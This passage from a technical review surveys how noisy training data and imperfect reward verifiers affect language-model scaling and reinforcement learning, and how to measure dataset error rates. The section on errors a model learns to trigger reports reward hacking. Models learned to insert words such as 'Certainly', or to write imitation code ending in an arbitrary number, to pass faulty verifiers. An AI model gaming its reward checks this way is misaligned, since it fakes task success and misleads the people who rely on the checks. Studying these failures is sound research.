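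The 182-fold range is also an extrapolation. The largest runs on filtered data used at most 8 billion parameters and 40 billion tokens, and Llama 3.1 took about 20,000 times as much compute as a run of that size. Over a gap that large, the difference between the two pairs of exponents above is enough to shift one dataset's best ratio about 34-fold relative to the other's. Small differences in the exponents could therefore account for most of the range.

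### How well the runs determine the constants

Whether those differences are real depends on how well the runs estimate the constants. Ardalani and colleagues found that a dataset with a high exponent almost always also had a high coefficient. The rank correlation was 0.88 to 0.93 between A and α and 0.96 to 0.97 between B and β. They interpret this to mean that an intervention that improves the exponent tends to make the coefficient worse.

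A poorly constrained fit would produce the same pattern. B is the size of the data term at one token, but the smallest dataset had 100 million tokens, so estimating B requires extending the curve far below the data. If the fit overestimates β by 0.05, it must also overestimate B by a factor of about three for the curve to still pass through the middle of the data, at around 2 billion tokens. The data term would then be off by only about 16% at 100 million and 40 billion tokens, and changes in the floor could offset part of that error. The forum posts and textbooks in the invented example differ by the same amounts, with one having a coefficient three times as high and an exponent 0.05 higher than the other.

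The paper's appendix confirms that the fits are often unstable. Of 299 combinations of training and test data, 59% gave an unrealistically low floor, below 0.1 nats. The five filtered datasets in the paper's main comparison have fitted floors between 0.05 and 0.50, compared with 1.69 and 1.82 in the two Chinchilla fits. When training and test text came from the same source, the floor was identifiable only with models of at least 2 billion parameters and datasets of at least 5 billion tokens. When models trained on web pages were tested on mathematics, the floor collapsed in every subset of the runs, and only β stayed moderately stable.

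An unrealistic floor does little harm within the range of the experiments, but it can dominate an extrapolation. Ardalani and colleagues report that removing exact duplicates left 83% of the text and cut the compute needed for a given loss 100-fold, and that also removing near-duplicates cut it 300-fold. They read these savings from curves that extend to 10^35 operations, with a fitted floor of 0.50 without deduplication and 0.05 with exact deduplication. As the loss approaches 0.50, the compute needed without deduplication grows without limit, so choosing a target loss closer to 0.50 can make the apparent saving arbitrarily large. The published ratios are also inconsistent. The paper reports that training after near-duplicate removal needs a tenth of the compute needed after exact deduplication, which implies a total saving of 1,000-fold rather than 300-fold.

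Ardalani and colleagues checked their conclusions by refitting the law with a penalty that pulls the floor towards a value calculated from word frequencies in the training and test text. The share of collapsed floors fell from 59% to 3.3%, but the datasets still had different exponents and coefficients. They conclude that unstable fits do not fully explain the differences.

This makes their case stronger but not conclusive. They point out that the differences between datasets are consistent across test collections, but they evaluated the same trained models on every collection, so a chance result in training would appear in all of them. The penalty also gives each dataset a different target for its floor, which can create differences in the other constants. Even after the refit, the median uncertainty of a predicted loss was 16%, or about 0.3 nats at a loss of 2, which is much larger than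 the effect of most data interventions. A more direct test would give all the datasets the same exponents, as Bansal and colleagues did, and measure how much worse the fit becomes.

The runs on rewritten text seem more reliable, perhaps because they extended to 200 billion tokens. For ordinary web text, question-and-answer text and their mixtures, the fitted floors lie between 1.41 and 1.53 and β between 0.29 and 0.34. Those exponents differ by at most 0.05, not much more than the variation Bansal and colleagues attribute to chance.

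### Why the best filter depends on the budget

Researchers have also seen curves cross in models they trained, and this evidence doesn't depend on interpreting fitted constants. But repeated data can explain a crossing more simply than a change in exponent can. A filtered dataset is smaller, so a long training run has to repeat it, and the model learns less from each repetition.

Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, measured this in CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions. They started with 128 million image–caption pairs and used a popular filter to keep the best 10%. After 128 million training samples, counting repeats, the model trained on filtered data was on average 7.5 points more accurate across 18 tasks than the model trained on unfiltered data. After about 450 million samples, the unfiltered model overtook it. By then, the filtered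 model had trained on each of its pairs about 35 times, compared with three or four times for the unfiltered model.

They describe the decline with a half-life. Error falls with the number of samples n roughly as n^b, where b is negative, and a more negative b means more useful data. On pass k + 1, the exponent shrinks to

b × (1/2)^(k/τ)

where τ is the number of passes after which the data is half as useful. The best tenth of the pool started at −0.18 and the fourth-best tenth at −0.10. After four passes, another pass through the best tenth was worth less than new data from the fourth-best, which implies a half-life of roughly four passes.

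According to the model, a developer should keep the best 10% of the pool for runs of up to 100 million samples, the best 20% for runs of up to 350 million and the best 30% beyond that. Trained models showed the same trend, performing best with 10% of the pool at 32 million samples and with 30% at 640 million.

Quality appears to change the exponent in Goyal and colleagues' results partly because of how they fitted the curve. They gave every part of the pool the same coefficient, so any difference in quality had to show up in the exponent or the half-life. Bansal and colleagues instead fixed the exponent and let the coefficient vary, so neither result shows which constant changed.

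For language models, Mohri and colleagues ran a similar comparison with 670 million tokens of unfiltered Common Crawl and five filtered versions, which kept between 2.1% and 50.4% of the text. They trained each model until it stopped improving or they reached their compute limit, and measured loss on cleaner collections of mostly educational and general web text. The unfiltered pool gave the worst results at low compute, but the best with models of at least 330 million parameters and enough training. With a model of 15 million parameters, it showed no sign of overtaking four of the five filtered versions.

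The crossing came later for larger pools. Mohri and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model on an unfiltered pool and on a version filtered in the style of RefinedWeb, a well-known web dataset. The unfiltered pool overtook the filtered version after about one pass for a pool of 670 million tokens, three passes for 2 billion and ten for 10 billion. From these results, they estimate that training on all 240 trillion tokens of their source would beat training on the filtered version at about 10^30 operations, which is about 2,000 times the compute of the largest pretraining run they cite.

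They reached almost the same number with two different assumptions about how long to train, but both calculations use the same crossing points, which come from pools at least 24,000 times smaller than the target. The evidence that a crossing exists is therefore much stronger than the evidence for where it occurs. Their own results favour filtering at current training budgets.

Repetition also does less harm if the developer increases weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters towards zero and discourages memorisation. In *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) compared RefinedWeb with DCLM-Baseline, which keeps the best-scoring tenth of it. Ten passes through the smaller dataset beat one pass through the larger one at several compute budgets, provided the researchers increased weight decay. In a model with 12.6 billion parameters, doubling the weight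 decay raised the average score on 22 tasks after ten passes from 0.489 to 0.523. A single pass over ten times as much equally filtered text scored 0.550, so repeated text was still less useful than new text.

This does not contradict Mohri and colleagues. Fang and colleagues held the total number of training tokens fixed, so the larger dataset never had to be repeated. They expect that if compute were much more plentiful than data, a few passes through the larger dataset would work better than many passes through the smaller one.

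Repetition may not be the whole explanation. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports runs in which models saw no text twice. The researchers ranked documents by their similarity to benchmark tasks and kept the top 3%, 10%, 30% or all of them. The best share to keep rose from 3% at 10^20 training operations to 30% at 10^23. If filtering only multiplied the value of each token by a constant, the strictest filter would have been best at every compute budget, so either filtering changes the curve or its effect depends on model size. The second explanation is plausible because the shift towards lighter filtering was much more gradual when the researchers kept the model the same size and only trained it for longer.

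The paper summarises the trend as growth in the best share in proportion to C^0.25, where C is compute. At that rate, a thousandfold increase in compute would raise the best share 5.6-fold, less than the tenfold increase from 3% to 30%, but the best share can't be located precisely with only four settings.

*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) describes a similar experiment with a different result. The researchers ranked documents with a quality classifier, varied model size and training length, and found no clear trend in the best share to keep once they allowed for variation between runs. They suggest that the other result depends on extrapolation. The different ranking methods could also be responsible, because documents that resemble a benchmark are not the same as documents that a classifier rates as well written. For language models, then, there is good evidence that lighter filtering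 works better at larger scale when the filtered data would run out, but the evidence is mixed when it would not.

### A law in which more training can do harm

All the curves so far fall as the model or dataset grows, even if they fall at different rates. Ouyang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Noisy Channels*, propose a law in which loss can also rise. They start from Shannon's formula for a radio channel, whose capacity is its bandwidth times log₂(1 + signal/noise), and treat model size as the bandwidth and training data as the signal:

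capacity = a·N^α · log₂(1 + b·D^β / (c·(DN)^γ + d·D^δ + e))

The loss is one divided by the capacity. The noise in the denominator has one part that grows with both data and model size, one that grows with data alone, and one that is constant. If γ or δ is larger than β, beyond some point each added token increases the noise more than the signal, so the capacity falls and the loss rises. The same happens with model size if γ is larger than α. The curve of loss against data or parameters is then U-shaped.

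They tested the law on public checkpoints of two model families, Pythia and OLMo 2. They disturbed the trained models by adding random noise to the parameters, fine-tuning on new tasks, or storing each parameter in only 2 to 4 bits. Without a disturbance, loss fell steadily as models grew and trained for longer, but a large enough disturbance made the longest-trained models worse than models trained for less time.

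The new law had an average R² of 0.96 (1 is a perfect fit) for Pythia models with noise added to their parameters, compared with 0.53 for the Chinchilla law. The new law has nine constants and the Chinchilla law has five, so a closer fit is not surprising. Its predictions for a larger model are better evidence. When fitted to models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and 180 billion tokens, it predicted the losses of a 12-billion-parameter model at up to 307 billion tokens with an R² of 0.85, while the older laws did worse than predicting the average loss every time.

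None of this shows that noisy training data causes a U-shaped curve. Ouyang and colleagues describe the term d·D^δ as noise from typos, ambiguities and contradictions in the data, but they controlled the noise in the finished model and did not vary the amount of any of these. A developer can use the law to assess whether a long-trained model will still work after compression, but not to estimate how much a 10% error rate in the training data will harm a model.

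The law also has no floor, so it is unsuitable for long extrapolations even where it fits well. The lay summary of *LLMs as Noisy Channels* suggests that the law could help researchers decide when not to scale. That use is reasonable for a model that will be compressed or fine-tuned, but it is untested for dirty data.

### Injected noise and real filters

Much of the disagreement about exponents comes from comparing different kinds of change. An experimenter who injects noise knows how many errors there are and can keep the topics and the amount of text the same. A filter removes some errors, but it also shrinks the dataset and changes its mix of topics. Some of the interventions that Ardalani and colleagues tested have little to do with errors, since a page can be accurate even if it is a duplicate, has short sentences or has few incoming links.

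In the translation experiments, filtering and injected noise had different effects at large scale, even though the exponents were similar. Unfiltered web pairs eventually gave the same loss as filtered ones, while injected noise left a gap that more data did not close. The most likely reason is that many of the discarded web pairs were adequate translations to which the filter gave low scores.

Mohri and colleagues provide more direct evidence by adding two kinds of junk to their 670-million-token pool. One was strings of invented words, which contain no information about language. The other was new web pages with their words in random order, in which words like "France" and "Paris" still tend to occur together. Both kinds harmed a model with 15 million parameters. With 330 million parameters and about 11 billion training tokens, models given shuffled pages did better than models given the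 pool alone, except when there were eight times as many shuffled tokens as ordinary ones. The advantage disappeared for the first word of a document, where there is no earlier text to indicate whether the page is shuffled.

They also derive a condition for when a filter helps. They model a trained language model as a weighted vote among the training examples most similar to the question. Let P be the weighted share of those examples that give the right answer, and let r be the share of wrong examples that the filter keeps, divided by the share of right ones that it keeps. Filtering then lowers the loss on the right answer by

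−ln(P + (1 − P)·r)

If 92% of the relevant pages are right, a perfect filter, with r = 0, lowers the loss by 0.08 nats. A filter that keeps wrong pages half as often as right ones lowers it by 0.04. A filter that keeps both equally often doesn't change it, and one that discards the pages that answer the question while keeping similar ones that are wrong makes the model worse. A filter that selects for good prose may have an r close to 1, because a false statement can be as well written as a true one. The formula overstates the benefit of filtering because it leaves out what the model loses by having fewer examples to learn from.

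A noise sweep is therefore a poor guide to how much a filter will help. A sweep that uses random tokens will usually overstate the gain from filtering, because random tokens have no value and the text a filter discards usually has some. It understates the gain when the discarded text is mostly plausible but wrong.

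## Whether noisy rewards slow learning or change what is learned

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own training text, and noise enters through the rewards. A developer can make up for reward errors with more training if they only slow learning, but more training may entrench the damage if they change what the model learns. A mathematical analysis by Rad and colleagues supports the view that random errors only slow learning. The best evidence that errors change what the model learns comes from experiments with wrong answer keys.

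### From the verifier's errors to the model's

The training loop from the first section, which compares each answer with others to the same question, is called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). An answer's weight is the number of standard deviations its reward is above or below the group's average. If every answer in the group gets the same reward, all the weights are zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

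Suppose a verifier accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of correct ones, and half of the model's answers are correct. In a large group of answers, the verifier accepts 45%, and the standard deviation of the rewards is 0.497. A correct answer has an average reward of 0.8, so its average weight is (0.8 − 0.45)/0.497, or +0.70. A wrong answer has an average reward of 0.1 and an average weight of −0.70. A perfect verifier would give weights of +1 and −1.

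Rad and colleagues summarise the verifier in one number,

J = 1 − FP − FN

where FP is the false-positive rate and FN the false-negative rate. J is the probability that the verifier accepts a correct answer minus the probability that it accepts a wrong one, which is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 in the example. The gap between the average weights of correct and wrong answers is J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards.

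Let p be the share of the model's answers to a question that are wrong. An update lowers the log-odds of a wrong answer by an amount proportional to p(1 − p) times the gap in weights, and a small change in the log-odds changes p by p(1 − p) times as much. Together these give

dp/dt = −η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²

where t is training time and η the learning rate. The verifier accepts a share q = 1 − FN − J·p of all answers, and σ² = q(1 − q).

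Every factor except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction:

- If J is above zero, the share of wrong answers falls towards zero, however noisy the verifier is.
- If J is zero, the verifier accepts correct and wrong answers equally often, and p does not drift either way.
- If J is below zero, wrong answers take over.

Rad and colleagues call this "rate, not fate", because the amount of noise changes how fast the model learns but not where it ends up. The equation has limits even for random errors. A model that never gets a question right has p = 1 and stays there, because it produces no correct answers to reinforce. The equation also treats each question separately.

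### How much slower learning can be

Rad and colleagues suggest that training with J = 0.5 takes about twice as many steps as training with a perfect verifier. This estimate holds while the model gets about half of its answers right, but their equation gives a much larger slowdown later. The share of wrong answers eventually falls in proportion to 1/t² with a perfect verifier, where t is the amount of training, but only 1/t if the verifier produces any false negatives. Halving the remaining errors then takes twice as much training instead of 1.4 times as much.

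The reason is the division by σ, the standard deviation of the rewards. When a model is nearly always right and the verifier is perfect, nearly all rewards are 1, σ is very small, and a rare mistake gets a large negative weight. A verifier that rejects 20% of correct answers keeps σ at about 0.4, so a real mistake gets a smaller negative weight, the same as a correct answer that was wrongly rejected.

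Solving the equation for the example verifier, starting with half of the answers wrong, gives these training times in units of 1/η:

| Share of wrong answers to reach | Perfect verifier | FP = 0.1, FN = 0.2 | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.0 | 1.7 times |
| 1% | 20 | 65 | 3.3 times |
| 0.1% | 63 | 580 | 9 times |

If all the errors were false positives, with FP = 0.3 and the same J of 0.7, the slowdown would stay between 1.2 and 1.3 times.

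The table assumes very large groups, but the groups used in practice are small. In a group of eight, a single rejected answer can't get a weight below −2.65, so even with a perfect verifier the errors eventually fall only as 1/t. The same calculation for groups of eight gives a slowdown that grows from 1.4 times at the start to 1.8 times at the end. For a verifier that rejects 70% of correct answers, the slowdown ends at about 4.5 times. Noise that only slows learning can therefore still require several times the compute, but the ninefold slowdown would require groups of thousands of answers.

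Noise can also change the end point if the developer adds a KL penalty, a common term that pulls the model back towards its starting behaviour. The model then stops improving where the pull of the rewards balances the penalty, and a lower J weakens the pull of the rewards but not the penalty. If a model starts at 50% wrong answers and the penalty would hold it at 7% with a perfect verifier, the same equation puts it at about 14% with the example verifier, and longer training would not help.

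### Tests on programming problems

Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, on 10,239 Python problems. They treated the unit test results as the truth and flipped them at random at chosen rates. They ran each setting five times, for 1,410 steps with groups of eight answers. The table shows accuracy on 594 other problems. Before training, accuracy on these was about 12.8%.

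| J | FP | FN | Accuracy after training | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% | −12.6 |

The change of direction at J = 0 is clear. The claim about the end point is untested because training stopped while the noisy runs were still behind, and Rad and colleagues leave open where those runs would have ended. A developer with a fixed budget would have lost more than a quarter of the gain at J = 0.7.

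At J = 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives. Rad and colleagues connect this to the 1/t² and 1/t rates, but those rates imply the opposite, because the slower one, 1/t, applies when there are false negatives. The early phase of training explains the result better. For a model that fails 87% of the time, the equation predicts learning 2.3 times as fast with false negatives as with false positives, or about 1.25 times as fast in groups of eight.

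This ordering may not hold generally. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports a grid of runs with false-positive and false-negative rates each between 5% and 50%. In ten pairs of runs with the two rates swapped, the run with more false negatives had the higher peak reward six times and the lower peak three times, with one tie. Each setting had one random seed, and the paper warns against inferring a general preference from the differences. Peak reward fell only slightly, from 0.892 with both rates at 5% to 0.869 with both at 30%.

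### Studies in which noisy rewards did little harm

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems and flipped the rewards for a random share of them, so that every correct answer to a flipped problem got 0 and every wrong one got 1. With 40% of problems flipped, accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, peaked at 72.02%, compared with 75.85% without noise. With 50% flipped, which makes J zero, the model failed to learn.

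Lv and colleagues then stopped checking answers and rewarded 40 phrases typical of careful reasoning, such as "First I need to". Accuracy still peaked at 70.21%, although it later fell because the model reasoned for so long that it ran out of space before answering. They conclude that reinforcement learning mostly brings out reasoning habits acquired in pretraining, so an answer can be worth rewarding even if its result is wrong. They limit this conclusion to models that already reason well. Llama-3.1-8B was much less tolerant of noise, and Gupta and Joshi report that it collapsed with 30% of questions flipped, although the predicted effect at J = 0.4 is only slower learning.

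The noise did more harm than this comparison suggests. Lv and colleagues put the starting accuracy at 5%, so noise seems to have removed only 3.8 points from a gain of 71. But Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, measured 41.6% for the same untrained model on the same benchmark. Much of the early gain probably came from learning to present answers in the required form, which almost any reward can teach. If the gain is measured from 41.6%, noise reduced it by about 11%. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu have criticised several such papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, because their starting scores differ from official or standardised evaluations.

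Shao and colleagues trained the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards that had little or nothing to do with correctness. Before this training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500.

| Reward given for | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| Matching the correct answer | 29.1 |
| Matching the untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Matching an answer labelled as incorrect | 24.1 |
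| Nothing (a coin flip) | 21.4 |
| Putting any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

A coin flip has J = 0, so the gain of 21.4 points must come from something the equation omits. Shao and colleagues trace it to clipping, a rule that limits how far one update can move the model. They show that clipping tends to strengthen whatever the model already does often, even when rewards are random. This model often wrote its reasoning as Python code, which it could not run. Its answers were right 60.9% of the time with code and 35% or less without it. During training, the share of answers with code rose from 65% to over 90%. When they turned clipping off, the gains no longer appeared reliably.

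Another possible explanation is that the model had memorised the benchmark. Gupta and Joshi cite evidence that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest of a MATH-500 problem from its first 60% in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On AIME 2025, a competition held after the model's training data ended, the rewards without correct answers changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

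Shao and colleagues found that the same rewards usually failed to help Llama and OLMo models. In the 2026 revision of their abstract, they warn that large gains on Qwen models may not reflect genuine improvements in capability.

### Re-checking the wrong answers

In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) checked by hand 20 of the answers that Shao and colleagues had labelled as incorrect and found that eight were correct. In some cases the answer key listed only one of several valid answers, and in others the checker had rejected an equivalent expression.

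They then asked GPT-5 Pro to list every valid answer to each problem, compared the supposedly wrong answers with the lists, and had GPT-5 look for equivalent answers that the comparison missed. This excluded 16.4% of the items and left 12,769 problems with wrong answers. Some of the remaining answers may still be correct, since the process excluded a much smaller share than the first 20 items suggested. However, a manual check of 100 of GPT-5's final judgements found no errors.

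Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored lower after training on the remaining wrong answers than after training on clean data, by 9.0 points on MATH-500, 10.0 on AIME and 8.5 on AMC, another competition. As the share of wrong answers rose from 10% to 100%, the average drop in score grew steadily from 1.5 to 9.8 points. A drop of 1.5 points could be chance on benchmarks of this size, but the steady trend does not suggest that any noise rate is safe.

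Zhu and Kang's re-check overturns the idea that wrong answers are nearly as good as right ones, but they go too far in calling the earlier findings invalid. With a single attempt at each problem, their model still did slightly better than the untrained one, and about as well as a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. This fits Shao and colleagues' suggestion that wrong answers may work partly as a reward for good format.

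It also found that, given several attempts per problem, the model trained on wrong answers solved fewer problems than the untrained model, by up to 6.1 points. Single-attempt accuracy does not show this loss. The model's answers to AIME problems also shrank from 1,343 to 932 tokens. The wrong answers came from the model's own mistakes, so it could earn rewards by repeating errors it already tended to make. Its average reward during training was 149% higher than with clean data.

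Random wrong answers did even more harm. When Zhu and Kang used random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 as the answer key, accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model's. This reverses the pattern in fine-tuning, where plausible errors did more harm than random ones.

### Errors in real database questions

Zhu and Kang also studied mistakes that people had made. They sampled 600 training examples from BIRD, a dataset for turning English questions into database queries (text-to-SQL). One author proposed corrections and another checked them. Together they corrected 372 examples, or 62%.

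They trained five models, with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters, on the original and the corrected versions. A query earned a reward if it returned the same result as the query in the dataset. On a separately corrected test set, the models trained on the original version scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower. This is the most useful result for developers, because the errors are natural, the models are large, and both versions came from the same 600 examples. It does not show how much a lower error rate would reduce scores, since the comparison has only two levels of noise. The small dataset may also have increased the harm, because the models trained on every mistake ten times.

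### Why a wrong answer key differs from a random error

The two sets of results are closer than their titles suggest. In Lv and colleagues' experiments, flipping 40% of rewards lowered the MATH-500 score by 3.8 points. In Zhu and Kang's, training with 50% wrong answers lowered it by a little over 3 points. Part of the dispute is about whether to call such a loss small.

The rest may come from averaging J over questions whose J values differ widely, though none of these experiments tests this directly. If a question's answer key is wrong, the verifier rejects every correct answer to it, so FN is 1 and J = −FP, where FP is the share of wrong answers that match the key. J is zero if the model never gives the keyed answer and negative if it sometimes does.

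Suppose 10% of the answer keys are wrong and the verifier is otherwise perfect. J is 1 on the questions with correct keys and zero or below on the rest, where more training can only reinforce the wrong answer or do nothing. Applying the equation to the average J, which is close to 0.9, would wrongly predict slightly slower learning and no lasting harm.

This can't be the whole explanation, because J was −1 on the questions that Lv and colleagues flipped. But their noise had less chance to accumulate. Flipping a question rewards every wrong answer to it, and wrong answers to different questions may have little in common, whereas an answer key built from the model's own mistakes rewards a particular habit. Lv and colleagues also report only the first 150 steps. At 128 questions per step, these cover about a third of their dataset, so the model need not have seen any question twice, while Zhu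 and Kang made three passes through their mathematics problems.

J also does not explain the damage from random numbers. The model almost never gives the number in the answer key, so J is barely below zero and the equation predicts almost no change. The collapse may occur because a lone match in a group of 16 gets a weight of +3.9. Such a match is usually a lucky guess, and guessing may then spread to other questions. The equation cannot represent that spread because it treats each question separately.

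### Errors that a model learns to trigger

J can also change during training. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.7 billion and 7 billion parameters to add and subtract decimal numbers, and built specific faults into a perfect verifier. Moderate random errors mostly delayed learning, as Rad and colleagues predict. A verifier that rejected correct answers in a certain format also mostly delayed learning, because the model learned to avoid that format.

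False positives that followed a pattern did lasting harm. When the verifier accepted answers close to the right number, nearly all wrong answers passed by about step 50. FP was then close to 1 and J close to 0, so learning stopped at a mediocre level. When another verifier accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, according to Gupta and Joshi's summary, compared with 85.6% for a clean run. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6% because the model had learned to write imitation code and put an arbitrary number at the end instead of doing the arithmetic.

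The error rate at the start of training did not predict these outcomes. Training could collapse completely even when the initial false-positive rate was very low, and in one comparison a verifier with fewer errors caused a collapse while one with more errors caused only a plateau. The outcome depends on whether the model produces the trigger often enough for the reward to reinforce it, and whether the habit that comes with it interferes with the task. In Gupta and Joshi's review, this distinction explains most of the apparent contradictions about noisy rewards.

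### Correcting rewards for known error rates

If the errors are random, a developer who knows the false positive rate (FP) and false negative rate (FN) can correct the rewards in the same way as the loss for noisy labels. Replacing each reward r with (r − FP)/J, where J = 1 − FP − FN, gives correct answers an average reward of 1 and wrong ones an average of 0. In the example with FP = 0.1 and FN = 0.2, an accepted answer gets 1.29 and a rejected one gets −0.14.

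GRPO cancels this correction, because subtracting a constant from every reward and dividing by another leaves the normalised weights unchanged, so developers have to apply the correction after normalisation. Egashira and colleagues describe one such correction as equivalent to changing the learning rate, which fits the view that random noise mainly slows learning.

A variant by Cai and colleagues needs only the false-negative rate, which they estimate by having a small model recheck about 10% of rejected answers. Gupta and Joshi report that the variant raised accuracy from 20.4% to 31.2% when the verifier rejected certain formats, but that gains with real verifiers were 1.2 to 2.8 points. It did not help with wrong answer keys. Zhu and Kang gave it the true noise rate at 50% wrong answers, and the model did no better than with ordinary GRPO. On the database questions, the variant stayed 5.1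 to 16.3 points behind training on corrected data. The method uses only an average noise rate, so it cannot identify which questions have the wrong key and reverse the reward on them.

Errors that occur together cause a similar problem. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between a checker's failures on eight answers to the same question, although the question's difficulty may explain part of it. At that correlation, the eight verdicts provide about as much information as 1.7 independent ones, so a larger group does little to average out the errors. Adding judges may not help much either, since nine leading language models used as judges provided about as much information as two independent votes.

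*Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) avoids estimating error rates and learns only from rejections, which it assumes the verifier makes with high confidence. The method suits a test suite that misses bugs but rarely fails a working program. It is unsuitable for a wrong answer key or for the mathematics checkers in Gupta and Joshi's review, which accepted few wrong answers but rejected 7% to 14% of correct ones on average. For those checkers, it is better to use a second verifier to recheck rejected answers. One system that does this, TinyV, added 2.6 to 2.8 points and increased the time per training step by 6%.

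The evidence on all these methods is narrow. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and few of the models had more than 32 billion parameters. Most of the tasks were mathematical, and Qwen may have memorised the benchmarks, which can make a poor reward look harmless. Researchers have tested most remedies against only one kind of error.

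## How to measure the rate and kind of noise in a dataset

To use any of these formulas, a developer needs to know how much of a dataset is wrong. The simplest way to find out is to draw items at random and check them by hand. Automatic methods can check millions of items, but they miss some errors and flag many correct items, so a developer still needs a hand-checked sample to interpret their output.

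### Checking a random sample by hand

If a reviewer checks n random items and finds that a share p of them is wrong, the 95% confidence interval for the whole dataset is roughly

p ± 1.96·√(p(1 − p)/n)

When about 10% of the items in a dataset are wrong, estimating the error rate to within 2 percentage points requires checking about 860 random items. Halving that margin requires checking four times as many. The size of the dataset makes almost no difference, so 860 random items give about as precise an estimate for a billion documents as for 100,000.

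The formula is unreliable when errors are rare. If the reviewer finds no errors in 100 items, the formula gives an interval of zero width, but a dataset with a noise rate of 3% would still produce an error-free sample of 100 about 5% of the time. An error-free sample of n items therefore rules out only rates above about 3/n. Khan and Misri use the Wilson interval, which works better for small counts. For 37 errors in 1,065 items, the interval runs from 2.5% to 4.8%.

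The estimate also depends on how the developer draws the sample. A random sample of documents estimates the share of bad documents, which differs from the share of bad tokens if long documents are worse than short ones. Ten pages from one website may all have the same decoding error, so they provide less information than ten pages from different sites. To estimate the noise rate for each topic, the developer needs enough documents from each one. With twelve topics of equal size, a sample of 860 tickets has about 72 per topic, and the margin of error at a 10% noise rate grows from 2 percentage points to 7.

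Reviewers make mistakes too. Suppose 5% of the labels are wrong, and the reviewer misses a fifth of these and objects to 5% of the correct ones. The reviewer then reports 8.75% errors, and more than half of the objections are mistaken. A developer who knows the reviewer's false-alarm rate FP and miss rate FN can recover the true rate as

(p − FP)/(1 − FP − FN)

which gives (8.75 − 5)/0.75 = 5% here. The denominator is the same J that describes a verifier in reinforcement learning.

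The accuracy of this correction depends on the error rates used in it. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) used AI models to judge the labels in part of ImageNet-Hard, a collection of photographs that image classifiers often get wrong. When the judges' error rates came from other sets of images, the corrected estimates of the share of mislabelled images ranged from 42% to 87%. When the error rates came from a comparison with human labels, the estimate was 48%, close to the 41% that people found directly. These figures don't apply to ImageNet as a whole, because a collection of images chosen for being hard to classify contains far more label errors than a random sample would.

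Careful checking is also slow. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) reports that seven annotators took about two years to review a dataset of scanned documents. They found a wrong or doubtful label on 11.8% of the test pages.

### What a second labeller can show

A cheaper method is to have a second person or model label the same items and count the disagreements. Suppose there are two possible labels, and both labellers make errors at the same rate e, independently of each other. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, so the disagreement rate is

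d = 2e(1 − e)

Solving for the error rate e gives e = (1 − √(1 − 2d))/2, where d is the share of items on which the two labellers disagree. If they disagree on 10% of items, each is wrong on about 5.3%. With more than two options, both labellers can be wrong and still disagree, but at low error rates this hardly changes the result.

The assumption of equal rates matters more. If the second labeller never makes a mistake, a disagreement rate of 10% means that 10% of the dataset's labels are wrong. If all the mistakes are the second labeller's, none are. A third labeller can settle this. For two independent labellers with error rates e₁ and e₂,

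1 − 2d₁₂ = (1 − 2e₁)(1 − 2e₂)

and three labellers give three such equations with three unknowns. Suppose the dataset's labels disagree with labeller A on 10% of items and with labeller B on 12%, while A and B disagree with each other on 6%. The error rates are then 8.4% for the dataset, 1.9% for A and 4.3% for B.

Shared errors make all these estimates too low, because labellers who make the same mistake agree. In Khan and Misri's ticket data, for example, the language model checked its own labels, which could not remove a mistake it made both times. A model from another family later disagreed with 3.5% of the test labels, ranging from 0.9% for questions about sentiment to 5.6% for the twelve support topics. If the two models' errors were independent and equally common, each would have an error rate of about 1.8%. But language models often fail on the same items. If both models gave the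 same wrong answer to another 2% of the items, the true error rate would more than double, and the disagreement rate would hardly change.

Labellers can also disagree because an item has no clear answer. *CourtGuard* (2026), which describes a system for applying safety policies, cites 81.68% agreement between annotators on whether the exchanges in the BeaverTails dataset are safe. By the formula, each annotator would be wrong about 10% of the time, but *CourtGuard* attributes much of the disagreement to borderline cases. In those cases, a second label measures how ambiguous the task is, and more careful annotators would still disagree.

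A dataset's noise rate depends on what the developer will use the labels for, and some apparent errors are correct labels for a different question. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), GPT-4o-mini judged 82.2% of the preferred responses in the dataset PKU-SafeRLHF to be unsafe. The annotators' task was to mark the safer of two responses, and both could be unsafe, so they had made fewer mistakes than that figure suggests. In Anthropic's preference dataset HH-RLHF, the model judged 87.2% of the rejected responses to be safe, because "rejected" there often means less helpful. The labels would still be wrong for a developer who wanted pairs of one safe and one unsafe response, and only 11.8% of the pairs from the two datasets met that description.

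### Confident learning

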